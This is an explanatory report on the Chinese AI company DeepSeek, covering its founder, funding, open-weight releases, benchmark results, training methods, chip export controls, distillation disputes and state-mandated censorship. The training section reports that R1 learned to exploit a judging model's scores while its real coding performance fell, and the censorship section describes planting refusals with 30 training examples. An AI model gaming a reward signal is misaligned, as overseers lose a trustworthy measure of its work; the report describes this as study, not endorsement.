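# DeepSeek: the company, its open-weight models and its safety record

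## What is DeepSeek, and what does it want to build?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and lets anyone download the strongest of them. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune in quantitative trading, where algorithms pick the trades. For three years he ran DeepSeek on his hedge fund's profits. The company became famous abroad in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a fall in technology shares. Liang has said from the start that he wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and he regards chatbots and revenue as by-products.

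### From hedge fund to AI laboratory

Liang co-founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. High-Flyer came to rely on machine learning for its trades, and in May 2023, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Liang set up DeepSeek to do long-term research. That month he told 暗涌Waves, a Chinese business outlet that belongs to the technology publisher 36Kr, that many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and tried several fields before they succeeded in finance, and that AGI was probably among the hardest things they could attempt next (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). DeepSeek was made a separate company because its models had no direct link to trading.

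High-Flyer paid for all of it. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces an English translation of Liang's second Waves interview (July 2024), ranked High-Flyer among China's top four quantitative funds, with a last valuation of $8 billion. At that time, DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money. By June 2026 it had raised some and was worth about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Its valuation was higher than that of its Chinese rival Moonshot AI ($30 billion) but lower than that of another, Zhipu AI ($95 billion).

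A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for their own purposes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, a common software licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Users pay nothing for the weights, and DeepSeek cannot recall a copy once someone has it. The company's income comes mainly from businesses that pay for its API, which lets their software send requests to models on DeepSeek's servers. Liang calls the practice open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because DeepSeek doesn't release its training data.

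The table gives the main releases. From V3 onward the dates follow the list on the website of DeepSeek (2025).

| Model | Released | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | A cheaper design that started a price war among Chinese developers |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Large general model, the base for R1 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers |
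| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | First DeepSeek model to reason while it uses tools |
| V4 | 24 April 2026 (preview) | Successor to V3.2; full release of the Pro version on 13 August |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026, update on 17 October | New architecture; handles images as well as text |

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, or weights, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Like V3, it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text, so a very large model needs fairly little computing power to run. The October update is the newest model on DeepSeek's list. The only later entry, dated 13 November, is a set of tools for building applications.

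### What Liang means by AGI

Liang rarely speaks in public. CGTN counted two interviews up to January 2025, both with Waves. The fullest account of his current aims is a leaked transcript of a talk he gave to investors online in May 2026, which lasted nearly four hours. The transcript spread across Chinese social media in July, but DeepSeek did not confirm it (Feng, 2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu published it with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that an AI had tidied it, and that names and figures might be wrong (虎嗅网, *梁文锋投资者交流会*, 2026). However, two reporters at a Chinese financial daily obtained confirmation from an institution that had invested in DeepSeek (李 and 温, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026), and Jiang had reported the gist of the meeting a month before the leak. The broad positions are probably Liang's own, but individual figures are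 less reliable.

Liang offers no formal definition of AGI. In *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited record from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), he describes a series of steps. Language models came first, followed in 2025 by chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that R1 made famous. The step for 2026 is agents, programs that carry out tasks with many stages, and continual learning should come next. Liang argues that AI already outperforms people when given complete context and instructions, but that it cannot replace an employee because nobody can write down everything the employee knows. In his view, an AI that could join a company and learn for two months could replace anyone.

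After that step he expects a "singularity", by which he means a long, gradual change. A model that keeps learning could do everything people do, including the research that produces its own successor. Robots that do housework and look after the old come last, since the earlier steps would make them easier to develop.

Liang sees AGI primarily as an AI researcher, a system that can build the next one, whereas OpenAI, according to Fidelity, defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of remarks compiled by the Chinese outlet "elsewhere", includes the remark that DeepSeek builds its models to be useful to itself first and to customers second, because this is the fastest way to AGI. Coding agents are therefore a high priority in its current work. Liang leaves out video generation because he sees no connection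 between it and intelligence, though he grants that it is a good business.

### Why he gives the models away

His reasons have shifted somewhat. In 2024 they were about culture and competition. He argued that secrecy could not stop others from catching up with OpenAI, and that a company that shared its work would gain "soft power", as Fidelity quotes him. In 2026 he added, in 李 and 温's version of his remarks to investors, that AI will be so large that history will discard any company that tries to keep the gains for itself. He said "restraint", meaning taking less than one could, raises the odds of reaching AGI. Publishing also gives the staff a sense of achievement and holds them together, and he called the team's stability the one interest he would not compromise on.

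DeepSeek sets its API prices so that the income pays back the hardware in ten months, which Liang equates with a sixfold return (the two figures agree if the hardware generates income for about five years). Other firms may download the weights and sell the same service, but he says they can't run the models as cheaply and so make no profit at that price. He concedes that openness would cost a company money if it wanted a hundredfold return.

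So the commercial case holds only if DeepSeek remains the cheapest host of its own models and its owners accept the smaller margin. Liang still told the meeting that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, adds that Liang planned to give the public the same models the company uses internally, not a weaker version.

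ChinaTalk observes that "the dangers of potential AGI never come up" in the founder's four-hour meeting with investors. That is a striking omission from a plan whose later steps include a model able to develop its own successor, with weights open to all. In 2024, ChinaTalk also found no mention of safety in the company's mission statement. However, founders are unlikely to voice their worries to investors, and DeepSeek has addressed safety elsewhere. In the paper on its first chatbot, it acknowledged the importance of safety and treated human values as a precondition for a truly helpful AI. In December 2026, it published conditions under which it would restrict the release of weights, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

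### The funding of 2026

Liang once ruled out outside funding, a stock market listing and commercialisation, according to 腾讯科技. He accepted outside funding in June 2026, on terms that left him in charge. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, an article by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, describes its structure. Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Except for the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund, outside investors bought shares in a partnership that Liang manages rather than in DeepSeek itself. They receive financial information and a preferential right to join later rounds, but they have no vote and cannot sell for five years. The state fund put 1 billion yuan directly into the company, with voting rights and no lock-up.

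Funding from patient investors without voting rights suits Liang, who places full commercialisation "very far" in the future. He told investors that the round had largely removed his greatest risk, losing his team, because employees now held valuable share options. DeepSeek also needed money for computing power, but Liang said that even the whole 50 billion yuan would not pay for training a model as big as the largest in existence.

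A second funding round was already under discussion when the transcript spread. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Liang told prospective investors to hold off because he was frustrated that others had published his candid remarks, including some about Nvidia chips. The planned valuation was about 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) before the new investment.

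The pause was short, and by late October DeepSeek had raised about $15 billion after lifting its target twice, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts the total at nearly $16 billion and counts powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that the money is for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Investors again bought in through a separate partnership. Its members include China Mobile, China Telecom, Tencent and CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

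DeepSeek may abandon its second refusal next. It is preparing for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Public shareholders could well ask for higher margins, and Liang reckons that openness would cost DeepSeek money at those margins.

### How capable the models are

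CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, made the most careful outside measurement. It ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers) and published the results on 1 May. Six of the nine show the pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
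| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hard security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics and science and far behind it in the last three tests.

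The ability score combines all this into one number, using a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic curve that turns any number into a probability. The odds of success for two models therefore differ by the same factor on every task. CAISI scaled the scores so that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 460/200). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, odds of 9 to 1, V4 Pro's odds are about 0.7 to 1, a success rate of about 42%. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the factor could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

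CAISI plotted the scores of the best American and Chinese models by release date to estimate the gap between them in time. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report supports a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time.

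CAISI has the stronger case in this disagreement, though its figure is imprecise. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. Two of the tests where V4 Pro did badly, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so no developer could have trained on the answers. But this also means outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The security score is partly an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also weights its five fields equally, which gives the three tests where V4 Pro trails most half the total weight across these nine benchmarks. A user who mainly wants mathematics would see hardly any lag.

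CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. It found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

In the leaked talk, three weeks after CAISI published, Liang himself put the distance to the US at anything from six months to two years. DeepSeek has since upgraded V4 Pro and released V4.1-Flash, which by the company's figures beats Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. The company says the October version scores higher still and finishes tasks faster (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). CAISI's eight-month figure applies to the April 2026 version of V4 Pro, which came before all of these releases.

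## How were V3 and R1 made so cheaply, and what do they show about chip controls?

DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost at $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. The figures are sound, but they cover only the final training runs. Many investors and politicians drew much broader conclusions from them.

### How V3 saves computing power

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) on any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that a router scores how well each of the 256 experts suits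 the token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then combines the outputs, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as many.

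The router in this design may come to favour a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only whether the router picks it. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text.

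V3 also saves memory when generating text. A model's attention mechanism normally stores data, called keys and values, for every earlier token. V3 stores a compressed version and rebuilds the keys and values from it. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for standard attention of the same dimensions. The compression mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. DeepSeek reduced the cost of training by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are half the usual length and faster for chips to process. DeepSeek says nobody had previously shown that this works for so large a model.

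US export controls clearly shaped one part of the engineering. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China to comply with the rules at the time. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. This is a serious handicap for V3 because its experts are spread across many chips. DeepSeek therefore wrote scheduling software that moves data while the chips are calculating, which hides nearly all of the delay.

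Most of the other ideas are older. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the use of mixture of experts in language models to a 2020 Google translation system. DeepSeek had already tested its own version, along with the compressed attention, in V2.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The R1 figures come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on that model, which *Nature* published in September 2025.

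| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Examples for training R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
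| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **Added by R1** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

DeepSeek's reported number of GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3's size and data and estimated about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Its dollar estimate of $2.9 million was lower than DeepSeek's because it assumed cheaper computing. V3 was therefore efficient, but its training cost was still consistent with the known relation between size, data and cost.

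As DeepSeek itself pointed out, the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and all the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which at a rough $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. Because the total covers only one training run, it isn't comparable to an American laboratory's annual budget, which covers a whole company. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is an outsider's guess and includes hardware that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, but its order of magnitude is a better guide to the cost of building a company that can train V3.

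### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first made R1-Zero from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded according to how well it does. The tasks came from mathematics, coding, science and logic, and all had answers that software could check. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, without being shown how to solve the problems.

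In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares every answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer's text more likely and the wrong answers' text less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step. A single right answer among 16 would get about +3.87, so rare successes count for more. The model learns nothing from a question if all the answers are right or all are wrong.

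This saves money because the usual method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, the usual method did considerably worse at its default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. The newer method therefore saves computing and tuning effort more than it improves results.

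R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem was counted. V3's training data, which ran to July 2024, may have included some of the problems, and DeepSeek concedes that its filters would miss reworded copies. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, so memorization can't explain much of the rise.

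The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work. After about step 8,000, it often interrupted itself with the word "wait". DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model discovered new ways of reasoning by itself. That seems partly right, but the researchers also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and they credit that change with a jump in both length and score. V3-Base's training data also contained a large amount of worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had in some form.

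R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and was poor at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 worked examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero and about the same as OpenAI's o1 (79.2%). The extra stages helped far more with everyday requests, raising the score on ArenaHard, where another model judges the answers, from 53.6 to 92.3.

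The training method depends on answers that software can check. Software couldn't check helpfulness, so DeepSeek had to use another model to score it. R1 learned to exploit that model's scoring, and in one experiment the reward kept rising while performance on coding problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

### The market fall of January 2025

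On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and the $5.6 million figure had been widely reported. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need ever more chips. They reasoned that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, the large American companies had ordered too many.

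Demand for chips rose instead. Within weeks, the largest American technology companies kept or raised their spending plans, and Chinese companies that wanted to run DeepSeek's models ordered more H20s, the chip Nvidia was then allowed to sell them. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October. When a model becomes cheaper to train and run, developers can train a better one for the same money, and customers use it more. Reasoning models add to the demand because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. The investors who sold Nvidia shares had also compared the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with other companies' entire budgets.

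### Have the controls failed?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the excitement that same month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat weaker than American models trained 7 to 10 months before it. At an ordinary rate of progress, such a model would therefore cost about an eighth as much to train as those American models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. An eighth of $40 million is $5 million, so V3 was roughly on trend. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

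Amodei added that efficiency makes controls more important, because a laboratory that gets more out of each chip will want more chips. He expected AI smarter than nearly all humans to need millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and controls could determine whether China had that many.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has argued the opposite for years. In 2025 he called the controls a failure that had given Chinese chipmakers the motive and the state support to catch up. In April 2026 he said in a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is milder. In it he argues that the world should build its AI on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and in greater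 numbers than anyone else. Both men have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Nvidia wants to sell to China.

Liang's remarks support Amodei's position. In his 2024 interview with Waves, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and attributed half of that gap to less efficient training and half to data. According to Stanciuc, he also spoke of China's dependence on Nvidia in the leaked investor talk, though by then money had become a limit too. He had little reason to exaggerate that dependence to potential investors, though he did have some reason to stress the need for computing power, since he was raising money for it.

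V3 and R1 are poor evidence that chip controls don't work. DeepSeek trained both on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules and that the US government didn't ban until October 2023. The models show that the first version of the controls was too loose to stop a skilled team, but they provide little evidence of what such a team could do if the rules had also blocked the H800. The claim that controls spurred efficiency has better support, because DeepSeek developed ways to work around slow chip-to-chip links. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies can apply them to far larger clusters.

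### Which chips DeepSeek has

High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US banned their sale to China in October 2022. DeepSeek used A100s for early experiments on a smaller model and then 512 H800s for R1 itself, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Chinese companies could once legally buy each of these chips, so nothing DeepSeek has disclosed about these two models implies smuggling.

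The evidence on later chips is mostly accusations. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips, and had sought access to data centres there. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. The accounts are consistent with each other, but none came with documents that outsiders could check.

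Smuggling in general is much better established, though the evidence doesn't show how many chips reached DeepSeek. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million chips of the H100's generation. They relied partly on public trade data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it first sent them. Some of the difference is ordinary servers that travelled through third countries. But machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI servers. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026)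 reported that Huang told senators on 3 December he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Ascend, but that after repeated technical failures DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. Running a model demands less of the software and the links between chips than training does, and DeepSeek has since released models that work on Ascend from launch. This suggests that in 2025 Chinese chips could already handle some of DeepSeek's computing, but not the training that determines how good its next model is.

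If DeepSeek did train on smuggled Blackwell chips, the export controls failed to stop it from getting them, but the company also went to great trouble to get chips that its efficiency was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the US allows in December 2026

American policy on chip exports to China has changed several times. Washington stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

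A House committee released records in November showing licences to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send (Inquisitr, 2026, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. In July, however, a US official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

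Beijing was now a large part of the reason, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that when Beijing let in the first H200s in August, it required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even 10,000 is a lot by the standards of V3, since that many chips as fast as the H800 could repeat its entire training in 12 days.

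The United States then tightened its controls again, with a rule in force since 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said it aimed to stop companies from getting round them by renting chips in third countries. The US official had accused DeepSeek of seeking this route, among others. But Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

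Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-class products to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The US licensing policy for the H200 was still in place at the start of December, but Nvidia was not using it. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

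Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to limit access to chips in the short term and to strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, over different periods. But Beijing refused to let in chips that Washington had already licensed, which suggests it would pursue self-sufficiency whether or not the US relaxed its rules.

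### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's 800,000 training examples, starting from weights published by Alibaba and Meta. The dispute concerns outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies' terms forbid customers from using those outputs to build competing models.

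OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 it told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their origin to get around its restrictions. The same month, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and said it had used request data to trace them to particular researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

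DeepSeek addressed the earlier suspicion in *DeepSeek-R1*. It wrote that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of this training. This statement predates Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

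Copying is unlikely to account for R1's central result. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, and R1-Zero improved through rewards for correct answers, with no worked examples to imitate. Distillation could matter more in later models. At the average length of R1's training examples, 150,000 exchanges would total about 800 million tokens. That is only 0.005% of the text V3 trained on, but 150,000 is nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1. Such a set could noticeably improve a model's reasoning or coding, but it could not replace the main training run or the chips needed for it.

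Tao cites a CNBC report that the tighter chip rules, combined with current American efforts to block distillation, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027.

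## How do Chinese rules shape what the models say and how they are released?

Any chatbot that a company offers to the public in mainland China must comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires these services to "adhere to core socialist values". The Measures also ban content that might encourage people to overthrow the state, threaten the country's security or weaken its unity, according to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike. Chinese websites already worked under similar limits, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and to 2020 rules on online content.

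A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set thresholds for the assessment. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list covers topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to answer many questions about China in terms the authorities accept, rather than refuse them all.

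The Measures cover only services offered to the public in China and don't require anyone to censor weights released for download abroad. But DeepSeek publishes the models behind its Chinese app, so whatever it trains into them to satisfy Chinese regulators also reaches foreign users.

### Filters around the model and training inside it

DeepSeek can restrict answers by adding a filter to its own app that checks what the model writes, or by training the model itself to refuse or to repeat the official position. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the app's filter, but the training still affects its answers.

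Questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown are the usual test of the models' censorship. When The Guardian asked the app in January 2025 what had happened there on 4 June, it replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." On other sensitive questions, users saw the app begin an answer and then erase it, as a separate filter would if it caught text the model had already produced. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy of R1 running outside DeepSeek's service, without the app's filter, also refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It used a different stock sentence and omitted its usual written-out reasoning.

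Outright refusals like this are rare in R1, perhaps partly because of the 5% ceiling on refusals. In 97.3% of the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, the model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on China with those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek's copy of R1 differed from them in all ten subject areas, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither copy stood out on American politics. Hosts set up the same weights in different ways, which may affect R1's censorship. The Amazon result doesn't show that all the censorship comes from DeepSeek's filters, because CrowdStrike found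 political refusals in the raw weights too. But users of a copy hosted by someone else can't assume it will behave like DeepSeek's.

### How much the models censor

Naseh and colleagues took their topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and used GPT-4o to write more. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because of this selection, R1's censorship rate on the set in English is 100%, but the set is useful for comparing other languages and models.

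| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics to get a fairer estimate of R1's own censorship rate. On 86 of the topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation that led to famine. Chinese censors had already singled out these 96 topics, so the figures don't describe ordinary questions about China.

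The table exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's failures. But DeepSeek built both models from V3-Base, so most of R1's extra censorship probably came from its later training. Training a model to censor needs very little material. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small Alibaba model trained on them censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to Chinese topics that the added examples had not mentioned.

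In September 2025, the US government's CAISI measured how often models repeat claims that the US government considers false. It compared R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with four American models on politically sensitive questions. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers are, since rates of 4% and 1% would produce it, and so would 80% and 20%.

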